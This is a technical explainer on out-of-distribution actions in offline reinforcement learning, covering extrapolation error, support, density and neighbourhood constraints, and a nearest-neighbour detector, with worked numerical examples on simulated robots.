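# Out-of-distribution actions in offline reinforcement learning: how policies tied to the data still leave it

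## Why are actions outside the data a problem?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. Usually the program learns online, by acting, observing the result and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it must instead work out a better way of deciding from a fixed set of decisions recorded earlier by a person or another controller, without trying anything itself. This suits robotics, driving and medicine, where logs are often plentiful and trial and error is expensive or dangerous. However, a new way of deciding can only beat the old one by differing from it, and the logs hold little or no evidence about most of the possible differences.

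Take a walking robot. At each moment it is in a state $s$ (its joint angles and speeds), the controller picks an action $a$ (a set of motor torques), and the robot earns a reward $r$ (say, distance covered) and arrives in a next state $s'$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

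$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is a long list of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$. For example, an old hand-tuned controller might have produced most of them and human operators the rest. The policy or mixture of policies that produced the transitions is called the behaviour policy, written $\beta$, and the learning algorithm usually has no access to it except through the dataset. Most methods also train a critic, $Q(s,a)$, a neural network that predicts the return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on.

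### One update of the critic

To train the critic, the algorithm draws one transition from the log and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' = \arg\max_{a} Q(s', a)$$

The log supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$. For $a'$, the formula uses whichever action the critic currently scores highest in $s'$, whether or not anyone ever took that action there.

Suppose the robot applied a small torque, earned a reward of 1 and landed in $s'$. Near $s'$ the log contains torques between −0.3 and 0.3, and the critic values them at about 50, which is roughly right. The log has no torque of 0.9 there, but the critic still outputs a value for it, which happens to be 80. The maximum is at 0.9, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the target becomes 80.2 instead of the 50.5 that the recorded torques would have given. The critic then learns a wrong value for a *recorded* action, and later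 updates spread the error to the states before it.

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) called this problem extrapolation error and traced it to three causes. First, the data may contain nothing near $(s', a')$. Second, when outcomes are random, the next states in the data may not reflect the true probabilities. Third, the critic's training loss gives most weight to common transitions, so the critic can fit poorly on the states and actions the new policy visits, even if there is some data there.

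How fast does the error build up? Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, give a bound. Let $e_k$ be the critic's total error after $k$ rounds of updating and $f_k$ the fresh error made in fitting round $k$. Then

$$e_k(s,a) \le f_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

Even if each backup adds an error of at most $f$, the accumulated error can reach $f/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100f$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. There is no reason to expect $f$ to be small for actions missing from the data, because training never compares the critic's estimates for those actions with anything.

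Taking the maximum of the critic's estimates favours overestimates, even when the errors average zero. If ten unrecorded actions are all truly worth 50, and the critic's errors on them are independent with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, the largest of the ten estimates will average about 65. Undervalued actions do no damage because they are not selected. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this problem, in which a policy trained to maximise the critic drifts towards unrecorded actions with erroneously high values.

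Online learning can correct overestimates by collecting new data. If the critic overrates a torque of 0.9, the robot tries it, falls over, and adds the fall to the data. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimation can even help online by encouraging exploration. Offline, the robot never tries the torque, so no new data corrects the estimate of 80.

### Three experiments on Hopper

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm in which a second network, the actor, learns to output the action that the critic rates highest. Their main task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In each experiment, one DDPG agent collected the data and another, with its own random starting weights, learned from those data, acting in the simulator only for evaluation. They used five random seeds.

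In the *final buffer* experiment, the collecting agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise added to its actions, and the offline agent then learned from all the data the collecting agent had stored. This setup was meant to help the offline agent by providing a wide variety of states and actions. The offline agent still did significantly worse than the collecting agent, and its value estimates were highly unstable.

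In the most revealing experiment, called *concurrent*, both agents trained side by side for a million steps with the same algorithm and the same stored transitions. Their initial weights differed, and only one of them acted in the environment. The other, the offline agent, performed much worse in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while the acting agent's stayed stable.

In the *imitation* experiment, the offline agent failed to learn the task at all, even though its data were a million transitions from a fully trained expert. An expert's log contains almost no examples of what happens after a bad action. The agent soon began choosing non-expert actions whose values its critic overestimated, and the value estimates diverged rapidly.

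More data of the same kind does not help. Kumar and colleagues trained another common algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Returns were negative while the critic predicted enormous positive ones, and enlarging the dataset did not close the gap. Coverage seems to matter more. Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG learned two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 steps of random actions, which was enough to cover such small spaces.

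Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that feeding estimates back into the target amplifies the failure but does not cause it. They reproduced the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games, where the actions are a short list of joystick moves, and found the same general failure. When they gave the passive agent the targets computed by the active one, its overestimation disappeared, but most of the performance gap remained. Even plain regression on observed returns, with no critic in the target, produced values bad enough to ruin the resulting policy. They attributed the failure to fitting a flexible network to a narrow set of actions, which can cause errors on rarely seen actions as well as absent ones. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) accordingly uses the looser phrase "weakly represented"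 for the actions whose values rest on extrapolation.

The same study offers direct evidence on the missing correction. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own actions, and vanished when half of it did.

### A case with no extrapolation error

The problem can be avoided entirely when there are finitely many states and actions and the world is deterministic, so that an action in a given state always leads to the same result. Fujimoto and colleagues call a policy batch-constrained if every state-action pair that it can reach appears in the data. They prove that the value computed from the data equals the true value, whatever the rewards, if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. This is because observing a deterministic transition once is enough to know it completely. If the data consists of whole trajectories and includes the starting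 state, at least one such policy exists. Q-learning with its maximum restricted to recorded actions then converges to the best batch-constrained policy, which does at least as well as $\beta$ from any recorded state.

A two-state example from the same paper makes the difference concrete. In state $s_0$, action $a_1$ earns a reward of 1; everything else earns 0. The data hold only the optimal cycle: $a_1$ in $s_0$, leading to $s_1$, then $a_0$ in $s_1$, leading back to $s_0$. A classical method that estimates an action's value by averaging over recorded uses of that action has one example of each, so it assigns the same value in both states:

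$$Q(\cdot, a_1) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad Q(\cdot, a_0) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ these are about 5.26 and 4.74. Both values are exactly right for the recorded pairs, but a policy that picks the larger one chooses $a_1$ everywhere, including in $s_1$, where that action earns nothing and never appears in the data. Restricting the choice to recorded actions restores the optimal cycle.

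The theorem does not apply directly to real robots. When outcomes are random, the data may need infinitely many observations to match the true probabilities. When torques are continuous, almost no state or action recurs exactly, so practical methods have to require something like closeness to the recorded data instead of an exact match. In BCQ, the algorithm that Fujimoto and colleagues built on this result, a model trained to imitate the data proposes actions and another network adjusts them slightly.

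### Imitation, divergence and risk

The plainest way to stay close to the data is to copy them. Behaviour cloning (BC) trains a policy by supervised learning to make the recorded actions probable:

$$L_{BC}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Behaviour cloning (BC) avoids a critic's errors because it doesn't use one, but it copies bad actions as well as good ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives an invented example of 100,000 logged decisions from a communication network. Of these, 97% are cautious, with an average reward of 16, and 3% are bolder, with an average of 21. Cloning the log yields a reward of about 16. Doing better requires estimating whether the bolder actions are better, which requires a critic. Many methods therefore train the policy on the critic's objective with the BC loss added as a penalty, which is called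 BC regularisation.

Two measures of how far a policy has moved from $\beta$ recur in this literature, both versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Forward KL averages over the behaviour policy's actions, reverse KL over the learned policy's own:

$$D_{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\left[\log\frac{\beta(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\right], \qquad D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}\right]$$

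Forward KL grows when $\pi$ neglects actions that $\beta$ takes, while reverse KL grows when $\pi$ takes actions that $\beta$ rarely takes. *RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026) notes that the BC loss equals forward KL up to a constant for any policy whose probabilities we can write down.

Average return can hide rare disasters, so work on safety often reports conditional value at risk (CVaR) as well. At level $\alpha$ it is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

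$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q(u)\, du$$

Here $q(u)$ is the return below which a share $u$ of outcomes falls. For 50 test runs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate is the mean of the five lowest returns.

### The D4RL locomotion datasets

Most measurements in this field come from D4RL, a public benchmark (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). Its locomotion tasks use three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. To make the "medium" data, Fu and colleagues trained a SAC policy online, stopped early and recorded a million steps of the half-trained policy. "Medium-replay" contains everything the training run stored by the time it reached the medium level. "Medium-expert" mixes expert data and weaker data in equal amounts. Scores run from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert.

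| Dataset | Transitions | BC score | Offline SAC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 2,000,000 | 35.8 | 1.8 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 2,000,000 | 6.4 | −0.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 2,000,000 | 111.9 | 1.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 101,000 | 38.4 | −2.4 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 100,930 | 11.3 | 1.9 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 200,920 | 11.8 | 3.5 |

The last column shows Fu and colleagues' results for SAC, whose policy is not tied to the data. Even on the medium-expert data, half of which come from an expert, SAC performs only about as well as random actions.

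*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) calls D4RL "still the default offline RL benchmark" but points out that it depends on simulator software that nobody maintains any more. *Minari* regenerates D4RL's maze, hand and kitchen tasks. For locomotion, it offers a new collection with stronger experts, so scores on that collection are not directly comparable with D4RL's.

Mixing sources also changes the shape of the data. If two controllers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ filled the log, the behaviour policy in a state is a weighted sum,

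$$\beta(a \mid s) = w(s)\,\beta_1(a \mid s) + \big(1-w(s)\big)\,\beta_2(a \mid s)$$

where $w(s)$ is the share of visits to $s$ that came from the first controller. Say the half-trained controller applies a torque near −0.4 in some state and the expert one near 0.4. The recorded actions then form two clusters, or modes, with a gap between them that holds almost no data. Fukazawa and colleagues describe medium-expert and medium-replay as typically multimodal for this reason. It will not be true of every state: both controllers have to pass through it, and they have to disagree once there. Medium-replay may well be the messier of the two, since its actions come from many successive versions of one policy, and neighbouring versions can blur into a single broad cluster.

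## What counts as an out-of-distribution action?

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning largely agree that out-of-distribution (OOD) actions are the danger, but they define them in at least four ways. Suppose the recorded torques cluster near −0.4 and 0.4, and the log contains 0.40 and 0.42 but nothing in between. A torque of 0 looks clearly unlike the data, while 0.41 is less clear. The definitions conflict even on these two torques.

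### Four definitions

The strictest definition counts an action as OOD if the dataset does not contain it in that state:

$$(s,a) \notin \mathcal{D}$$

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) attributes extrapolation error to state-action pairs that are missing from the dataset. Its experiments use Atari games, where joystick moves are discrete and checking whether the log contains a particular one is meaningful. Continuous torques almost never match a recorded one exactly, so by this definition even the controller that produced the log would almost always be taking OOD actions.

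A looser definition uses the support of the behaviour policy, meaning the set of actions it can take. Zhang, So and colleagues (2026), in *LASER*, define it as the set where the probability density is positive, as does *ReFORM* (2026):

$$\mathrm{supp}(\beta(\cdot \mid s)) = \{a : \beta(a \mid s) > 0\}$$

The support-based definition fails in the opposite direction because it counts no action as OOD under a Gaussian policy. An action ten standard deviations from the mean has about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ of the peak density. No realistic log will contain it, but its density is still above zero, so it is in the support. If the controller has no randomness, however, the support is a single torque, and even the smallest deviation from it is OOD.

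The usual repair is to require more than a trace of density. An action is then OOD if

$$\beta(a \mid s) \le \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. Kumar and colleagues restrict policies in this way, and so do Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the reason: actions with zero or very small probability rarely appear in the dataset.

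*BRAC+* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2021) uses the same rule and gives a one-dimensional example with two modes. About 30% of the actions cluster around −2, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the rest around 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The density at 0 is roughly 0.0002, about 1/3,000 of the density at the higher peak. A threshold of 0.01 excludes 0 from the support, whereas the zero-density rule includes it.

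They also point out that a neural-network policy over continuous actions cannot give exactly zero probability to everything outside the support. They therefore settle for an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\beta(a \mid s)\big] > \tau$$

This is much weaker. Suppose a policy chooses actions with density 4 half the time and actions with density 0 the other half. Its average density is 2, so it passes at $\tau = 1$ even though half its actions are OOD. A policy's leakage in a state, $\delta$, is the probability it gives to OOD actions, which here is 0.5. Wu and colleagues make a similar compromise across states. Ideally the log-density would exceed the threshold in every state, but they constrain only its average over the states in the data, so well-supported actions in most states can offset an unsupported one elsewhere.

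$\tau$ also has no natural value, because density depends on the action's units and number of dimensions. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 peaks at about 4 in one dimension and about 4,000 in six. Kumar and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off, since a high threshold may exclude the best actions and a low one admits actions for which the critic has little training data. Wu and colleagues show that if excluding low-density actions lowers the optimal values by at most $c$ in one backup, the total loss is at most $c/(1-\gamma)$, or $100c$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

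The last definition uses distance. Fujimoto and colleagues had already listed a small distance between the chosen actions and the data as the most important aim of a batch-constrained policy. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a rule, under which an action is OOD if it is farther than $\epsilon$ from every recorded action in that state:

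$$\min_{(s,a_i)\in\mathcal{D}} \|a - a_i\| > \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the torque of 0.41 is in distribution and the torque of 0 is not, which is what intuition suggests.

The distance rule behaves like a density threshold that falls as data accumulate. If the log contains $n$ actions for a state $s$, the expected number within $\epsilon$ of $a$ is about $n\,\beta(a \mid s)\,V_d\,\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of action dimensions and $V_d$ is the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1. An action whose density is well below $1/(n V_d \epsilon^d)$ will therefore usually have no recorded neighbour within $\epsilon$.

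To explain why closeness should make the critic more reliable, Mao and colleagues cite a result for an idealised two-layer network of infinite width. If an unrecorded action is at most $\epsilon$ away from a recorded one, the difference between the network's values for them has an upper bound with two terms, one growing with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and the other with $\epsilon$. The bound includes an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to work out how small $\epsilon$ needs to be.

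### Constraints on actions and on whole policies

Mao and colleagues sort offline methods into four types according to how they restrict the choice of action.

| Constraint | What it allows in state $s$ | Assessment by Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Any policy with $D(\pi, \beta) \le \epsilon$ | Simple, but limited by the overall quality of $\beta$ |
| Sample | Recorded actions only | Avoids extrapolation error, but cannot generalise beyond the data |
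| Support | Actions with $\beta(a \mid s) > \tau$ | Least restrictive, but needs an accurate model of $\beta$ |
| Neighbourhood | Actions within $\epsilon$ of a recorded one | Approximates the support without modelling $\beta$ |

The density constraint limits how far the policy's whole distribution may move from the behaviour policy, as measured by $D$, which could be forward or reverse KL. Unlike the rest, it does not classify individual actions. Kumar and colleagues give a case where this constraint is too strict. If the behaviour policy is close to uniform, a policy that has to resemble it will act almost at random, even if the data is enough to learn a good policy. A support constraint would let the policy put all its probability on the best action within the support.

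A density constraint can also be too loose. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. If $D$ is total variation and the limit is 0.1, the policy may move a tenth of its probability anywhere, including into a gap.

Mao and colleagues support the charge of strictness with a theorem. If either KL divergence is at most $2\epsilon$, or total variation is at most $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, then the policy's expected return $\eta(\pi)$ satisfies

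$$\eta(\pi) \le \eta(\beta) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. But with $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the last term is $20{,}000\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and no policy can earn more than 100 in total. The theorem only rules anything out if $\epsilon$ is below 1/40,000. Kumar and colleagues' uniform example is probably the better argument.

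The boundaries between the types are open to dispute. For instance, Mao and colleagues list BCQ under support constraints, but Kumar and colleagues say it implicitly keeps the policy's distribution close to $\beta$, much as behaviour cloning does.

### Can balls around the data stand in for the support?

The case for the neighbourhood constraint rests partly on a theorem that Mao and colleagues prove for a single fixed state. Let $S$ be the support of $\beta$ in that state, which they assume to be closed and bounded, and let the log hold $n$ independent draws from $\beta$. Put a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each draw, and let $U$ be the union of the balls. Then, with probability at least $1-p$, no point of $S$ is farther than $\epsilon$ from $U$ and no point of $U$ is farther than $\epsilon$ from $S$, provided that

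$$n \ge \frac{\log N(S, \epsilon/2) + \log(1/p)}{C_0\,(\epsilon/2)^d}$$

$N(S, \epsilon/2)$ is the number of balls of radius $\epsilon/2$ needed to cover $S$. The constant $C_0$ comes from an assumption called standardness, under which the probability of drawing an action within $r$ of $x$ is at least $C_0 r^d$ for every action $x$ in $S$ and every radius $r$ up to some limit $r_0$. The theorem also needs $\epsilon \le 2r_0$.

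To prove this, we cover $S$ with $N$ balls of radius $\epsilon/2$. By standardness, each ball has probability at least $C_0(\epsilon/2)^d$, so the chance that all $n$ draws miss a particular ball is at most $e^{-nC_0(\epsilon/2)^d}$. The chance that any ball stays empty is at most $N$ times this, which the condition on $n$ keeps below $p$. If no ball is empty, every supported action shares a ball with a recorded action and is therefore within $\epsilon$ of it. The other direction holds for any $n$, because every point of $U$ is within $\epsilon$ of a recorded action, and recorded actions are in the support.

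The sample requirement only prevents the distance rule from rejecting, for lack of data, actions that $\beta$ does take. However much data there is, the rule can still accept actions up to $\epsilon$ outside the support. If a gap in the support is narrower than $2\epsilon$, the balls on either side can cover it completely.

Standardness allows gaps between modes, because the gaps are not part of $S$. It excludes distributions with too little probability near the edge of their support. For example, if the density is $2x$ between 0 and 1, the probability within $r$ of the edge at 0 is $r^2$, which is less than $C_0 r$ for small enough $r$, whatever the value of $C_0$.

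The theorem also doesn't match the constraint it is meant to approximate. Mao and colleagues define the support constraint with a density threshold, but $S$ in the theorem is the full support, however low the density. The support of a Gaussian cut off at the torque limits, for example, is the entire permitted range, so with enough data the balls would fill that range and no permitted action would be OOD. For any realistic $n$, though, the tails are so thin that the balls would cover only the denser region. This may well be what a user wants, but the theorem does not establish it.

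The theorem can require a lot of data. HalfCheetah and Walker2d have six action dimensions, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the factor $(\epsilon/2)^{-6}$ alone is $6.4 \times 10^7$. A concentrated behaviour policy has a large $C_0$, which offsets some of this. For example, if $\beta$ is uniform over a six-dimensional cube with sides of 0.2, $C_0$ is about 1,260, and at $p = 0.05$ the theorem requires roughly half a million actions, all in the same state.

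The requirement is sufficient, but fewer actions might also be enough. Some of the growth with dimension is unavoidable, though. If the support were the full range from −1 to 1 in all six dimensions, covering it would take at least 12 million balls of radius 0.1.

Even in D4RL's medium datasets, a continuous state usually appears only once, so $n = 1$. Any practical version has to use actions from similar states, or rely on a neural network to generalise between states, as Mao and colleagues' algorithm does. Both approaches assume that behaviour changes smoothly from state to state, an assumption the theorem does not cover.

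### The data's support and the imitator's support

Since $\beta$ is unknown, many methods train a model to imitate it and then restrict the policy to actions the imitator can produce. Fukazawa and colleagues write $\mathcal{S}_G(s)$ for the region where an imitator $G$ places its probability. This region need not match the support of $\beta$. An imitator that blends the two torque modes can have 0 in its support, even though 0 is far from every recorded action.

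*LASER* and *ReFORM* both train an imitator, a model that turns random noise into actions like those in the dataset, and then train a second policy to choose the noise. If the chosen noise stays within the range used in training, the resulting action is guaranteed to be in the imitator's support, but it is in the dataset's support only if the imitator is accurate. *ReFORM* describes the two supports as approximately equal, while in *LASER* Zhang and colleagues warn that a poorly learned model may produce actions outside the dataset's support.

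The same problem affects density thresholds. Wu and colleagues estimate $\beta$ with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct the recorded actions, and use a lower bound on the autoencoder's log-density. Their method can therefore favour an action that $\beta$ rarely takes because the autoencoder overestimates its density. It is clearer to use "support" alone only for the behaviour policy's support, and to write "the imitator's support" for the imitator's.

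### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

All these definitions take the state as given, but the state may also be unlike anything in the log. A torque of 0.9 during normal walking is an OOD action in a familiar state. If the robot is lying on its back and the log contains no falls, the state is OOD. The old controller would still output some torque there, perhaps a small one, and that torque would count as supported under a density definition, even though the critic was not trained on any data about what follows it.

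Staying near recorded actions gives only limited protection against unfamiliar states. Mao and colleagues compare a policy that stays within $\epsilon$ of recorded actions with one that takes only recorded actions. If the next-state probabilities change by at most $K$ per unit change in the action, the total variation distance between the states the two policies visit is at most

$$\frac{\gamma K \epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

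For $K = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 4.95. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not rule out small deviations at each step adding up to a very different walk.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, therefore test actions and states separately. They call an OOD action beneficial if a learned model predicts that it leads to a familiar state at least as valuable as the one reached by the best in-distribution action, and detrimental otherwise. This prediction is itself an extrapolation, because the model is trained on the same log, which contains few or no similar actions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the model's accuracy.

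### A ring of risky actions around a safe centre

A small test problem by Fukazawa and colleagues separates whether an action is supported by the data from whether it is harmful. It has 10,000 recorded actions, each a point in a square from −1 to 1 in both dimensions. There is only one dummy state and each action earns a single reward, so unfamiliar states cannot arise.

- **The ring:** 80% of the actions lie at a distance of 0.9 ± 0.04 from the origin. Each earns about 9 (standard deviation 0.3), but with probability 0.05 it also incurs a penalty of 40.
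- **The centre:** 20% of the actions cluster around the origin, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. Each earns about 5 (standard deviation 0.3), with no penalty.

Between distances of 0.4 and 0.7 from the origin, we would expect fewer than one of the 10,000 recorded actions. Compare an unrecorded action very close to the origin with one in the gap, at a distance of 0.6:

| Definition of OOD | Near the origin | At distance 0.6 |
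|---|---|---|
| Not in the dataset | OOD | OOD |
| Zero density | In distribution | In distribution |
| Density at most 0.01 | In distribution | OOD |
| Farther than 0.1 from every recorded action | In distribution | OOD |

Under the zero-density rule, the gap counts as in-distribution because the central cluster is Gaussian. Its density at a distance of 0.6 is still positive, at about $5 \times 10^{-8}$. The result of the distance rule depends on the radius. At $\epsilon = 0.35$, the balls around the ring and the centre would meet and the gap would disappear.

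On average, the ring is the better choice. Its mean reward is $9 - 0.05 \times 40 = 7$, against 5 for the centre. The order reverses if we look at the worst tenth of outcomes, as CVaR at level 0.1 does. For the ring, half of that tenth consists of penalised actions, which earn about $9 - 40 = -31$. The other half consists of the lowest unpenalised rewards, which average about 8.4:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(\text{ring}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(-31) + \tfrac{1}{2}(8.4) \approx -11$$

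For the centre, it is the mean of the lowest tenth of a Gaussian around 5, which is about 4.5.

The ring actions are dangerous, even though they are well supported under every definition except exact membership of the dataset. The log contains about 8,000 of them, roughly 400 with the penalty, so a critic can estimate their average and risk accurately. Keeping a policy within the support would not steer it away from them.

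An unsupported action may be harmless. The construction specifies no reward for actions in the gap, so they could all earn 5, like the centre, or all earn −40. The dataset would be essentially the same in either case, and the same actions would count as OOD under every definition.

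## How is it measured with nearest-neighbour distances?

Continuous states rarely recur, so Fukazawa and colleagues apply the distance rule to actions from similar states. They use the resulting detector to estimate a policy's OOD action rate, the share of its actions that the detector flags as OOD.

### The detector step by step

1. Run the trained policy in the simulator and save every state $s_t$ and action $a_t$.
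2. For each $s_t$, find the $k = 10$ closest states in the log.
3. Collect the ten actions recorded in those states.
4. Measure the Euclidean distance $d_t$ from $a_t$ to the closest of the ten. Actions run from −1 to 1 in each dimension.
5. Do the same for the recorded transitions and take the median $m$ of their distances. Leave each transition out of its own search, since it would otherwise find itself at distance zero.
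6. Flag $a_t$ as OOD if $d_t > \kappa m$, with $\kappa = 3$.

The OOD action rate is then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{act}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[d_t > \kappa m\big]$$

where $T$ is the number of actions in all the test runs together, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Fukazawa and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation over random seeds.

The formula pools the steps from all runs, so long runs dominate the result. Suppose a walker falls after 20 steps in one run, all of them flagged, and walks for 500 steps in a second run with none flagged. The pooled rate is 20/520, or about 4%, whereas the average of the two runs' rates is 50%.

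### A worked example

Suppose the state is one number, the robot's lean in degrees, and the action is one torque. The log holds eight transitions, and we use $k = 3$ instead of 10 to keep the arithmetic short.

| Transition | Lean | Torque | Distance to the closest torque in the three nearest other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | −0.40 | 0.05 |
| C | 3 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
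| D | 6 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| E | 30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| F | 32 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| G | 35 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| H | 39 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The three states nearest to A's are those of B, C and D. Their torques are −0.40, 0.44 and −0.45, and the closest to A's torque is 0.44, at a distance of 0.04. The median of the last column is 0.035, so the threshold is $3 \times 0.035 = 0.105$.

Now suppose that the trained policy takes four actions:

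| Lean | Torque | Torques in the three nearest states | Distance | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.44, −0.40, 0.40 | 0.10 | No |
| 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.44, −0.40, 0.40 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 33 | 0.14 | 0.12, 0.16, 0.10 | 0.02 | No |
| 33 | 0.40 | 0.12, 0.16, 0.10 | 0.24 | Yes |

The OOD action rate is 50%. The torque of 0.05 is in the gap between two modes. The torque of 0.40 appears in the log only when the robot is nearly upright, and the log has no similar torque at a lean of 33 degrees.

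We would miss both if we compared actions without their states. *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes 51,200 actions from each of three policies and 51,200 from the dataset, and compares them with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat plot. Such a plot would not show that a torque of 0.40 is unusual at 33 degrees. The paper also concludes from its plots that BCQ's actions on HalfCheetah's "random" dataset are almost entirely OOD. That is hard to take literally, because the actions of a random policy presumably cover much of the permitted range. t-SNE mostly preserves which points are close together, but not the distances between clusters, so clusters that look separate may not be far apart in torque.

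### Changing κ, k and the scale

The same four actions can give almost any rate, depending on the settings:

| $k$ | $\kappa$ | Threshold | OOD action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.07 | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.105 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.28 | 25% |
| 1 | 3 | 1.26 | 0% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.105 | 0% |

Raising $\kappa$ can only lower the rate, but the effect of $k$ is less predictable. With $k = 1$, A is compared only with B, which has the closest state but a torque of the opposite sign, so A's distance is 0.80. Several distances like this raise the median to 0.42, and the detector flags nothing. With $k = 8$, every action is compared with all eight neighbours, so the state has no effect. The torque of 0.05 is then not flagged because it is close to the 0.10 recorded at a lean of 30 degrees.

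$k$ has to be large enough to include actions from every mode in a state and small enough for the neighbouring states to be comparable. Ten may well be reasonable for a million transitions, but a mode that supplies 5% of the actions will be missing from ten independent draws about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). The detector would then flag well-supported actions from that mode. Fukazawa and colleagues give rates only for $k = 10$ and $\kappa = 3$.

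The detector can also be too lenient, because a single stray recorded action makes everything near it pass. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) use a stricter test for image classification in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They convert each image to a list of numbers with a neural network and measure the distance to the $k$-th closest training image, so that one odd training image is not enough to make a new image pass. They choose $k$ by validation from values between 1 and 5,000, settling on 50 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and 200 for a similar dataset with more classes. Ten neighbours would be too few to copy this directly for actions, because with two modes, the fifth-closest of ten actions could easily be in the other mode.

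The result depends on the scale of one motor's torques relative to another's, but multiplying all the torques by ten has no effect because the median grows by the same factor. Suppose a robot's knee torques vary widely in the log, its ankle torques have a standard deviation of only 0.02, and the median distance is 0.05. The threshold is then 0.15, so an ankle torque five standard deviations from normal (0.1 away) can pass. Scaling every motor to the range from −1 to 1 does not prevent this, because that range reflects the motor's limits rather than the logged torques. Dividing each torque by its standard deviation would prevent it, but would also magnify noise in motors that hardly move.

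The scale of the states also matters, because it affects which states count as close. Joint speeds usually vary more than joint angles, so without rescaling they would dominate the distance. Fukazawa and colleagues standardise the states for their two alternative detectors, but do not say whether they do so here. The type of distance can matter too. In *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*, Gao, Zhao and Liu (2026) create synthetic transitions by blending neighbouring ones, and check them against the simulator. On Walker2d's medium data, the errors were smaller when they chose neighbours by the largest difference in any one dimension instead of by Euclidean distance.

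### Missing the gap between the ring and the centre

The detector's threshold acts as a radius around each data point, and a large enough radius covers the gap in the ring-and-centre dataset. If each mode extends two standard deviations, the central cluster ends 0.20 from the origin and the ring begins at 0.82. The middle of the gap is at 0.51, about 0.31 from the edge of either mode. With a threshold above 0.31, the detector flags no actions in the gap.

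All the states in this dataset are dummy zeros, so all 10,000 are tied as the nearest. If we therefore compare each action with every recorded action, the median distance is about 0.005. With $\kappa = 3$, the threshold is then only about 0.014, and the detector flags the gap easily.

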